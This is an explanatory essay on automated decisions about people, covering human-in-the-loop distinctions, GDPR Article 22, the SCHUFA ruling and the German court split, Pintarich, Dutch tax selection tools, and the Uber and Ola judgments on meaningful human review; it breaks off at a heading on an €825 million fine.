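# Automated decisions with no human in the loop: when a system's output takes effect directly on a person

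## What it means for the system to be the decision-maker

An automated decision system is software whose output settles, or helps to settle, what happens to a particular person: whether she gets the loan, keeps the benefit or owes the fine. The person on whom the decision takes effect is the decision subject. The public body or company that uses the system on her is the operator. Where the operator did not build the software itself, the company that did is the vendor. (The EU's AI Act has its own names for the two, deployer and provider.)

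Systems of this kind have been common for years. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and that computers settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns the Dutch submit each year. Civil servants handle the rest, such as cases with a fraud warning. At the opposite end are systems that give an official a score and let her decide. The hard cases lie between these two, where a person is involved but her effect on the decision is not obvious.

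### From an output to a smaller payment

Take a benefits agency with an overpayment detector, a program that compares what claimants declared with what their employers reported and picks out people who seem to have received too much. The agency could install it in four ways:

- (a) The detector puts a name on an officer's list with a suggested reduction. The officer looks into it and decides what to do, if anything.
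- (b) The detector drafts the reduction, which goes out once an officer signs it.
- (c) The detector schedules the reduction, which takes effect after 14 days unless an officer vetoes it.
- (d) The detector cuts the payment at once.

The program can be identical in all four cases, but the route from output to effect differs. The detector produces an output, such as "this claimant received €1,200 too much". Someone or something then adopts that output as the agency's decision. The decision takes effect when next month's payment is reduced, and somebody may correct it later.

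In (a) the software only produces the output, while in (d) it performs every step except correction. Adoption is the easiest step to overlook because it isn't a separate event in (c) and (d). The agency approved all the reductions in advance when it configured the system, so nobody approves each one individually. Knowing who or what puts a decision into effect tells us little about who made it. Even in (a) a computer will probably run the payments, but the decision is still the officer's.

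Engineers usually divide the work into four stages, which Shneiderman (2020) lists in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. For decisions about people, it helps to add correction as a separate stage. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission legislation, asks them to consider whether a decision that a person substitutes for the system's is itself open to merits review, a fresh look at whether it was the right decision. The question makes sense only if there are two decisions, the system's and then the person's. So if a system cuts a claimant's payment in January and a person restores it in March, she has still been subject to an automated decision and has lived on less for two months.

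### Gates and switches

People commonly describe these arrangements as having a human "in" or "on" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that this spatial metaphor now covers almost anything, from someone who labels training data to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them.

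One way to apply the test is to ask what would happen if the officer were out sick for a month. Under (b), the reductions would go unsigned and every claimant would keep her full payment. Under (c), every reduction would still take effect on day 14.

On this view the officer is the decision-maker in (a) and, at least formally, in (b). The system is the decision-maker in (d), and also in (c) whenever nobody intervenes. When an officer vetoes a reduction in (c), her act becomes necessary to that outcome, so she has decided that case, although the process as a whole still runs without her. Baum and Laux also consider the person who watches without intervening. Suppose the officer opens a file on day 3, finds the reduction correct and closes the file. She has had no causal effect on the outcome. But if this officer would have stopped the reduction in this file had it been wrong, that matters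 a good deal to the claimant.

The older way of sorting such arrangements is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978 and Shneiderman reproduces in full. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, always at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human. Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind rather than degree, because the system goes from needing the human's approval to acting unless the human stops it.

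| Version | If the officer does nothing | Level | Officer's position | What settles the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Advice | Payment continues | 4 | In the loop | The officer |
| (b) Signature | Payment continues | 5 | In the loop | The officer, at least formally |
| (c) 14-day veto | Payment falls on day 14 | 6 | On the loop | The system, unless an officer vetoes |
| (d) Immediate cut | Payment falls at once | 7 to 10 | Outside, until someone seeks a correction | The system |

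The "human" in the scale is the person working with the computer, so an agency that sends every claimant a notice of her reduction does not reach level 7 by doing so, because the claimant is not on the scale. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000, as Shneiderman recounts, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Sources also differ on which side of the break counts as having a human in the loop. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) includes a scale from the American Bureau of Shipping that separates approval from the timed veto, as Baum and Laux do, but labels the veto "human in the loop". An operator's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop is therefore not very informative unless we know what happens when the human does nothing.

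The law need not follow the causal account either. As Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so even version (a) might count as one.

### How a signature or a veto wears away

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how decisions on Dutch student grants moved from the officials' own judgement to something like (b), and then to something like (d). In the 1960s the officials who awarded grants knew many of their students and had wide freedom to judge. The first computers stored records and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Officials were still formally responsible,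 but in practice they pressed a button. A 1986 statute made the change official. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

Were the button-pressers in the loop? By Baum and Laux's definition they were, because a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes. They add that someone who rubber-stamps, approving outputs without examining them, provides no oversight. That seems the right way to put it, though it also shows how little the causal test settles by itself. It establishes that the process would have stopped without the official. Whether the student gained anything from the official's being there is a further matter, and the law has its own tests for it. (Read literally, the definition might even let in the clerks who came after 1986, since without typing there was no decision.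 Baum and Laux allow that the answer depends on where one takes the process to begin. If it begins once the data are in, the clerks are outside it.)

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews several reasons why a person's signature can become a formality. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They show automation bias, the tendency to go along with a system's output even when it is wrong. And as they do less of the underlying work, they no longer understand it well enough to notice a mistake. The paper is about AI agents, software that carries out tasks in many steps, and much of its evidence on approvals comes from programmers, so it applies to benefits officers only by analogy. But an officer with a queue of mostly correct drafts is in much the same position. *A model for types and levels of human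 interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

A veto can weaken even if every officer stays alert. Suppose the detector schedules 10,000 reductions a fortnight and the agency has 20 officers to check them. Each officer gets 50 files per working day, or nine minutes a file. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the officers can examine one file in five, and the other 8,000 reductions take effect just as they would under (d). Under (b), the same staffing would produce a backlog that managers could see, and officers would be under pressure to sign faster. Either way, the evidence will be in the agency's logs, not its organisation chart. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

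### Rules, models and the people who set them

None of this requires artificial intelligence. The detector might apply a fixed rule, such as reducing the payment if reported income exceeds declared income by more than €50 in two consecutive months. Or it might be a learned model, which uses patterns in past overpayment cases to give each claimant a probability, say 0.87, that the agency compares with a cut-off of 0.85. Either type could be used in any of the four versions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information commissioner (OAIC), urges agencies to disclose every type they use, including simple calculators. At Services Australia, the agency that handles the country's welfare claims, about 95% of automated workflows are rules-based, according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI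 use*. That figure includes partly automated work and plain data retrieval, so it is not a count of decisions made without a person.

The people who write the rules and choose the cut-offs influence the process, but they don't decide individual cases in advance. Baum and Laux describe a kind of person on the loop who sets limits beforehand and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. This person also influences only the process, as does an auditor who reads last week's reductions and adjusts the settings for next week's.

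System designers still have considerable influence. Bovens and Zouridis point out that designers must choose definitions and give vague terms a precise meaning, and that the student grant software contained an interpretation of the travel expenses rules that the administrative court rejected. Zouridis and colleagues call these designers the new street-level bureaucrats, a term normally used for officials who deal with citizens face to face, though the designers never see an individual case.

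Because of that difference, setting a rule is not the same as deciding a case. Until 1990 a Dutch public prosecutor could lower a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the automated system that replaced this procedure, the fine was fixed whatever the circumstances. Whoever wrote the new rule may have thought hard about speeding, but can't have considered the missing sign on this driver's road. An official bound by a strict rule sometimes decides no more than the machine does, but an official with the file open can at least notice that the data are wrong or that the rule was never meant for a case like this one.

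### Why operators remove the person

The most obvious reason to let a system make decisions is volume. Services Australia's *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) puts the agency's claims for 2023–24 at 468.5 million. At five minutes a claim and 1,700 working hours a year, processing them manually would take about 23,000 full-time staff. The agency says automation lets its staff spend more time on people with complex needs.

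The speed and cost of a decision depend on how many people handle it. A contested Dutch speeding ticket used to pass from the police officer to the prosecutor and then to a judge. After 1990, a camera recorded the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computers issued the fine.

Consistency is the reason to automate decisions that carries the most moral weight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) lists it among the benefits of a well-designed system. Human officials can be inconsistent. At the old Dutch grants office, they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Software with no field for sewing or cars cannot base a decision on either.

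How well the reasons hold depends on the law the agency applies. Bovens and Zouridis observe that a statute with an if/then structure translates easily into a decision tree, whereas one that requires officials to weigh interests does not. Operators may still automate such decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* quotes Ed Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, objecting to a bill that would let a minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement.

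### Two kinds of error

A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) summarises an Australian investigation into automatic decisions that cancelled people's income support without regard to their circumstances, a real counterpart of version (d). These may be wrongful adverse decisions, in which the decision subject loses something she should have kept. The opposite mistake is a wrongful favourable decision, as when the detector misses an overpayment and the agency keeps paying too much.

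The cut-off trades wrongful reductions against missed overpayments. If 2,000 of 100,000 claimants have been overpaid, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will reduce 1,800 payments correctly and 980 incorrectly, so about 35% of its reductions are wrong. Raising the cut-off so that it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% lowers the wrongful reductions to 98 but raises the missed overpayments from 200 to 800. At the lower cut-off, an officer under (a) might catch some of the 980 errors before any money stops, whereas under (d) all 980 claimants lose income before they can contest the reduction.

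When a system misses an overpayment, the government loses the money at first, but the claimant may have to repay it if the agency later finds the mistake and sends her a debt notice. Operators are also less likely to hear about overpayments than underpayments. In the Dutch student grants system after 1986, a person looked at an application only when a student objected, and students who received too much had no reason to object.

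## When a system's output counts as a decision

Under the causal test, the officer makes the decision in version (a) of the benefits example, where the detector only gives advice. EU data protection law can give a different answer, because it treats an output as a decision if the effect on the person is serious enough, even if a human acts last. By contrast, an Australian court has held that there is no decision until somebody has reached a conclusion. This matters to the claimant because the legal limits on automated decisions, and many of the ways to challenge one, apply only if there is a decision.

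### From a French statute to Article 22

The European rule goes back to France's data protection act of January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involve judging a person's conduct. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile, but not as the only basis.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive kept the "only basis" version but covered only decisions that had legal effects for a person or significantly affected them. It gave people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their creditworthiness or their performance at work. A program that only multiplied income by a tax rate fell outside the rule because it did not evaluate the person.

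The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018. Article 22(1) concerns "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", which produces legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" her. Profiling means using personal data to analyse or predict things about someone, such as her reliability. The word "including" suggests that profiling is an example and no longer a requirement. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reads it this way in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), where it applies Article 22 to tax assessments that a computer draws up from the taxpayer's own figures.

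So Article 22(1) has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

- There is a decision.
- It is based solely on automated processing.
- It has a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counts any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision, whatever its form. It regrets the Dutch translation, *besluit*, because the word has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law. On this reading, the first condition, that there must be a decision, excludes very little, and most disputes are about the decision's effect.

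A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, for example by giving them a fine, a permit or a tax assessment. Other effects are harder to classify. For these, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draws on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which consider whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it could exclude the person or discriminate against them. Having to send in more information normally doesn't count as a significant effect, even if it takes some time and trouble, but small effects can become significant if they are repeated.

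The regulator also holds that the test is the kind of decision and its potential effect on people, so a decision can count even if it did not harm the individual. An automatic loan approval therefore counts as a decision, just as an automatic refusal does. This makes sense for a rule about how operators may set up a process, because they have to know whether the rule applies before they know the outcome for each person.

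### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how creditworthy consumers are. It gives each consumer a score that estimates how likely she is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate the score, SCHUFA groups her with people who have similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* reprints the judgment that made SCHUFA well known among data protection lawyers.

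A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to sign contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

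On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it is. It took the conditions in turn:

- **Decision.** The GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
- **Solely automated.** A computer produced the score, and scoring is a form of profiling. Because the Court had located the decision at SCHUFA, it did not need to ask what the bank's staff did afterwards. (Noguera notes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan.)
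- **Effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though it was the bank that turned her down.

The Court's other reason was that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA knows how it arrived at the score, but would then not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires only for automated decisions. The bank might have to give her that information, but generally doesn't have it.

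The same score can therefore be a decision or not, depending on what someone else does with it. A SCHUFA score is a decision if a bank rejects nearly everyone below a cut-off, but probably not if another lender uses it only to choose between two otherwise equal applicants, even though SCHUFA ran the same calculation both times. This is awkward for SCHUFA, which may not know how each customer uses its scores, but it follows from defining decisions by their effects. The detector's output in version (a) may likewise count as a decision if the officers nearly always cut the payment of anyone on the list.

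When a system passes a score to a third party, the condition in doubt is whether the score has the required effect on the person, and that depends on facts about the third party.

### How German courts have split

The Court of Justice accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders draw strongly on the score. Within two weeks of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) observed in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the Court had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. German courts have disagreed about both questions since.

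The trial courts that PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* surveys sided with consumers:

- **Leipzig, 29 May 2024.** The regional court held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough, and prohibited the automated calculation and forwarding of scores.
- **Bamberg, 26 March 2025.** The regional court inferred decisive influence from letters by banks and from the fact that businesses pay for the score. It barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by purely automated means, and awarded €1,000.
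- **Bayreuth, 29 April 2025.** The regional court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, which in the court's view it had not done. It awarded €3,000 for several violations.

SCHUFA announced that it would appeal against all three.

Higher regional courts have mostly required more proof. PayTechLaw lists a Munich decision of 25 February 2025 that required specific proof that the score determined the individual decision. On 24 June 2025 the Nuremberg court rejected the Leipzig approach in substance, reasoning that a mere possibility or abstract risk of influence is not enough (OLG Nürnberg, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). On 14 July another Munich panel saw no basis for an injunction unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch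 gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score*, 2025). The Nuremberg and July Munich rulings are indicative orders, in which a court tells the parties how it intends to rule, so they carry less weight than final judgments.

OQ's own dispute had meanwhile returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. On 19 November 2025 the court ruled that SCHUFA had not properly explained how it reached a score of 85.96% for a consumer whose loan application then failed, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the disagreement in a separate case about what SCHUFA must disclose. At a hearing on 18 June 2026, its judges leaned towards the view that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision, and they scheduled their ruling for 21 October 2026 (ad-hoc-news,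 2026).

The higher courts are right that the Court of Justice created no presumption. They can also point to German credit law, which requires lenders to consider factors such as income and assets as well, although PayTechLaw notes that it is disputed how strictly this applies to small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers. But requiring the consumer to prove what happened in her own case seems to be the wrong test, because the finding that persuaded the Court of Justice was about how banks treat low scores in general. The natural evidence would be a comparison of applicants with similar incomes just below and just above a lender's cut-off. If the lender refuses 95% of those below it and 20% of those above, the score largely determines the outcome. A high refusal rate among low scorers would not show this alone, since many of them may also have low incomes. Only the lender has these figures,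 so a strict burden of proof on the consumer brings back part of the gap that the Court of Justice wanted to close.

### Must somebody have made up their mind?

The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* in 2018. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest on it. A tax officer typed some details into a template program, which produced a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. According to the letter, the sum included the interest. Mr Pintarich paid it on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest, and argued that nobody had decided to waive it.

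Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Mr Pintarich had the outward expression, but no officer had concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He reasoned that agencies already used computers to make decisions in bulk, and that the legal idea of a decision has to allow for decisions that involve no human thought. He was also troubled that the majority's view would let an agency send someone a letter that any reasonable reader would take for a decision, wait for her to act on it, and then disown it by pointing to what was or wasn't in an official's mind.

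The majority's mental-process view has some merit. If a faulty template told 10,000 people that they owed nothing, we might not want the tax office to lose the money because of a typing error. But if a faulty template sent 10,000 people demands for debts that no official had considered, none of them would have received a decision either. This might help a person with a good lawyer, who could argue that the demand has no legal force. Most people would simply pay, though, and someone who asked a tribunal to review the decision might learn that there was none to review.

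The two approaches partly concern different questions. The judges in *Pintarich* had to decide whether an official had used a legal power, while Article 22 is meant to protect people from what a system does to them. A debt notice can be invalid because nobody exercised the power to issue it, and its recipient can still need protection from it. A problem arises when that protection depends on a valid decision.

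In some areas, Australia's parliament has passed laws that treat a computer program's decision as an official's. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for programs to make decisions, which then count as the head's own. A claimant whose payment a program has cut can therefore appeal as if an official had cut it. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 makes the same provision for the immigration minister. *Pintarich* did not concern a clause of this kind.

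The statute's deeming rule attributes automated decisions to the head of the department, but it is less helpful for identifying which outputs are decisions. Suppose one program calculates an overpayment, another puts the claimant on a list for recovery, and a third prints the notice. We still need some other way to tell which of these outputs, if any, is a decision.

### Selection for a check

A fraud or error check is a good test of the effect condition, because being selected doesn't change what a person owes. The Dutch tax authority checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules. If no rule is triggered, the computer issues the assessment; otherwise, the return may go to an official for a manual check. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a rule that selects first-time home owners because they often make mistakes. This is profiling, since the rule predicts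 an error from membership of a group, and the regulator adds that the people who are not selected have been profiled too.

The regulator accepts that selecting a return, or not selecting it, is a decision based on profiling. It then asks what follows from it, and distinguishes three situations:

- **The computer issues the assessment without a check.** The assessment has a legal effect and is solely automated, so Article 22 applies to it. The earlier choice not to select the return has no significant effect of its own, because the taxpayer is simply assessed on the figures she declared.
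- **An official checks the return and then issues the assessment.** The assessment still has a legal effect, but if the official's involvement is meaningful, it is not a solely automated decision.
- **Selection has other effects on the taxpayer.** Extra questions, a later assessment and even a full audit of a business's books are normally not significant. Being selected again every year because of an earlier selection may be. So may a risk label that the authority stores or shares with other bodies, and an unannounced home visit for which the computer's selection is the only reason.

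Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 taxpayers, and 500 people in each have made an error in their own favour. The rules select 40% of the first group and 4% of the second for checking. If officials find every error in the returns they check, they will correct 200 returns in the first group and 20 in the second. The regulator does not regard a higher chance of being caught as significant in itself, and it is hard to disagree, since nobody has a right to an undetected error. However, officials will also check 3,800 correct returns in the first group, against 380 in the second. Having a correct return checked once is a nuisance, but if it happens to the same people year after year, it starts to look like a significant effect. The regulator takes a similar view of groups that face a structurally and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations.

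A Dutch member of parliament asked the government whether this position is more lenient than *SCHUFA*. The government answered that it is not, in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). In *SCHUFA*, a low credit score almost always led to a refusal, whereas a tax return selected for a check may or may not be corrected. The two positions are therefore consistent, but only if the outcome of the check is really open. If officials nearly always correct the returns that the computer selects, and do so because it selected them, the selection plays the same role as OQ's score.

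The Dutch data protection regulator counted more than 100 selection tools in use at the tax authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)*, 2025). The tax authority reported human involvement for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and for some it didn't know. Selection without human involvement is not unlawful if it has no significant effect, but somebody has to establish that it has none. The regulator told the tax authority to examine the tools one by one. In an answer published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), Dutch ministers conceded that the norms for automated risk selection had not yet settled.

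### Early filters

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) looks at processes that combine automated and human stages. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. A program rejects 900, and recruiters read the other 100 and hire five people. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, even though no one looked at about nine in ten of the applicants it turned down.

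It is unclear whether the decision here is solely automated, because that depends on when we say it was made. If there is a single decision at the end, people made it. If each applicant receives her own decision when her application fails, 900 of them received a solely automated one. The second description seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because the recruiters' careful reading did nothing for applicants whose files never reached them. It also fits *SCHUFA*, where the Court refused to treat an earlier step as mere preparation when it largely settled the outcome. The rule also requires a significant effect on the person, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

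A ranking is a less clear-cut case. If the program ranks all 1,000 applicants and the recruiters read from the top until they have filled the posts, the program has rejected nobody, but an applicant in 800th place is no better off than under the first system. Binns and Veale also ask whether a stage is significant because of what it could do to anyone who passes through it, or only because of what it does to the people it excludes. They doubt that courts and regulators will find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, suggests that a series of automated steps could fall under Article 22 if their combined effect on a person's livelihood, credit or benefits is large enough. This would cover the ranking, but someone would have to reconstruct the whole process, which may involve several companies.

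### Suspensions and advertisements

A taxi platform's software might block a driver's account on suspicion of fraud until a member of staff reviews the case two days later. The block is a solely automated decision because it takes effect before anyone examines it. It is less clear whether two days without work is a significant effect. In 2021, a district court in Amsterdam found that a temporary block of this kind by Uber had no significant effect because it had no lasting consequences.

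Later rulings point to a stricter view of what platforms may automate. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on cases about the taxi platforms Uber and Ola, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes from them that effects on a driver's work and income matter, especially when one decision follows another. A driver who earns €120 a day loses €240 during a two-day block. Whether that is significant depends on how much she has to live on, and a third block in the same month is worse than the first. Mike distinguishes between missing out on a single transaction, which he thinks falls below the threshold, and an assessment that changes someone's standing in a system and therefore her future opportunities. By that standard, a two-day block that leaves a fraud flag on the account is more serious than one that leaves no record.

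On the broad reading, software makes a decision each time it chooses which advertisement to show someone, but whether the effect is significant is again in doubt. The European guidelines treat the effect of most targeted advertising as insignificant, with an exception where an advertiser exploits a known weakness, for instance by repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

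An advertisement that the software withholds is a harder case, because the person doesn't know she has missed anything. Suppose a job advertisement goes almost entirely to men, and one in 100 of the 100,000 women who didn't see it would have applied. The employer loses 1,000 applications from women. That is a large effect on women as a group, but each woman has lost a 1% chance of applying for a job she might not have got. Article 22 concerns effects on individuals, so it is poorly suited to a harm spread this thinly. Discrimination law is more likely to apply, because it can compare how an employer's practice affects men and women.

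## How much human involvement takes a decision out of the category

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators consider a decision solely automated unless a person's involvement in it is meaningful. They have never accepted a literal reading of "solely", which would let an operator avoid the rule by paying someone to press Enter before each output took effect.

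In the benefits example, an officer who investigates every name on the detector's list clearly does enough to take the decision out of the category. Signing a stack of reductions unread clearly isn't enough, and most arrangements fall somewhere between the two. Operators care a great deal about whether their decisions fall in the category, because their legal duties depend on it.

### Four tests

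The EU's data protection authorities set out the first detailed test in their 2017 guidelines on automated decisions. They warned that an operator cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply computer-generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect operators to record what part people play in the process and at what stage.

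The UK has since put the idea into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", but required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed a fuller account. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March, the person must:

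- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She must do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Nor does it count to have designed the system, or to have typed in the data. (The clerks who entered Dutch student grant applications after 1986 would therefore fail the test.)

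The ICO's consultation closed in May, and a legal briefing, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), forecast the final guidance for that summer. But on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the final version had probably not been published by then. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due before 2027.

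The Dutch data protection regulator, which also enforces Article 22, opened a consultation on its own test in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it argued in the draft that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when there is reason to. It also warned that working conditions such as time pressure and confusing screens can undermine a review.

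The California privacy agency's regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these requirements is not met, the technology falls under the rules.

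| | EU guidelines, 2017 | UK Article 22A and ICO draft, 2026 | Dutch draft, 2025 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | As in the EU guidelines | The output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks | As in the EU guidelines | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
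| Time | No express requirement | Before the decision is applied; no minimum duration | Warns against time pressure | No express requirement |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has discretion to alter the decision | Can overrule the algorithm | Can make or change the decision |
| Evidence of use | Actual influence on the result; a record of people's part in the process | Review in every case; a record of how the person was involved | Overrules when there is reason to | Reviews and analyses the output |

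None of the four sets a minimum time per case, which is sensible because a parking fine with one photograph takes less time to review than a disability claim. But the information requirement often implies a minimum. If a file takes four minutes to read and the reviewer approved it after four seconds, she can't have considered its contents.

"Actual influence" also needs careful interpretation. Suppose one officer reads 100 files, finds every reduction correct and approves them all, while her colleague approves 100 without opening any. Neither has changed an outcome, but it would be odd to conclude that the first officer wasn't meaningfully involved just because the detector made no mistakes. Whether she was depends on what she would have done with a wrong reduction, and we can't infer that from an override rate without knowing how many of the outputs were wrong. If officers approve 10,000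 reductions without changing any and a later audit finds errors in 5% of them, they approved about 500 wrong ones.

Because the ICO insists on human involvement in every case, decisions made by the same program on the same day can fall into different categories. In version (c) of the benefits example, the 14-day veto, officers had time to check only 2,000 of 10,000 reductions. Those 2,000 decisions can have meaningful human involvement, because an officer considered them before they took effect and could have stopped them. The other 8,000 are solely automated. A claimant can't tell from the notice which kind of decision she received.

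### Uber's fraud team and Ola's scores

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to a real team of reviewers in one of three related judgments about Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal because it suspected them of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decision and that Uber therefore had to explain it to them.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said its software flagged suspicious behaviour, but a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two members had to agree before the company removed a driver. The district court in Amsterdam had accepted this account in 2021 and found that the removals were not solely automated.

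The Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or that anyone had talked to the drivers before removing them. On the evidence before it, the court considered the human contribution little more than symbolic. The removals were solely automated decisions with a significant effect, so Uber owed the drivers meaningful information about how it had made those decisions.

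The district court was largely satisfied by Uber's description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted proof that the same procedure had worked as described. Requiring two people to agree can be a strong safeguard, but a description of the rule doesn't show whether it is one, because that depends on how the reviewers work. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrongful removals, only a quarter get past both. But if each assumes that the flag is probably right and that the other has checked it, nearly all of them get through.

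The point about talking to drivers also goes further than most of the written tests. Suppose the software flags a driver for long detours that he took because a bridge was closed. A reviewer may study all of Uber's data carefully and still not learn about the closure. The ICO asks the reviewer to consider the data on which the decision was based, which might not help this driver. California's "any other information that is relevant" seems wide enough to include his explanation, though it doesn't specify how hard the reviewer must look for it.

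The Ola case was mainly about scoring. Ola gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and used them in allocating rides. The court held that these, too, involved automated decisions that Ola had to explain. In the third judgment, it reached a similar conclusion about the software Uber used to match drivers to passengers and set fares. No employee looks at a ride before the software offers it, so there was less to argue about over human involvement, and the harder question was whether the effects on drivers were serious enough.

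### The €825 million fine

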